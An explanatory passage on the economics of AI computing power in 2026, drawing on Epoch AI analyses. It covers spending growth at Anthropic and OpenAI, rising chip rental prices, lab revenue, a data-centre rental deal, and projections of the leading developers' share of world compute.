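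The same trend appears to have continued in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the world's compute is growing 2.6-fold a year. If both companies still pay last year's price per unit of compute, both are gaining share of the world's compute. But rental prices for graphics chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. If OpenAI paid 30 percent more, its threefold spending would buy only 2.3 times as much compute, and its share would fall. Long contracts at earlier prices protect it from much of that increase.

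Their revenue allows the two companies to keep buying computing power. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) reports that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of these chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind's total compute at the end of 2025.

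Some of a developer's growth in computing power can come from renting another developer's chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent one of SpaceX's two Memphis data centres and part of the other. The fully rented site has computing power equivalent to about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly half of SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025. Such a deal changes which company leads in computing power but doesn't shift any of it from narrow systems to general ones.

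In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and increase their compute fourfold a year. If the world total triples each year, their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, their share reaches 80 percent in just over three years.

That growth can't continue for long at the present level of investment. Once the largest developers use most of the world's compute, their share can't keep rising, and their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. The hyperscalers were already on course to reach the point, by the third quarter of 2026, where they spent more on construction and equipment than their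 businesses brought in.

The compute used by narrow systems can grow even as their share of the world's total falls. If that share fell by a third in a year when the total grew 2.6-fold, narrow systems would have about 1.7 times as much compute at the end of the year as at the start. Companies such as Meta also have a good reason to protect their recommender systems, because the advertising those systems support helps pay for research on general-purpose models.
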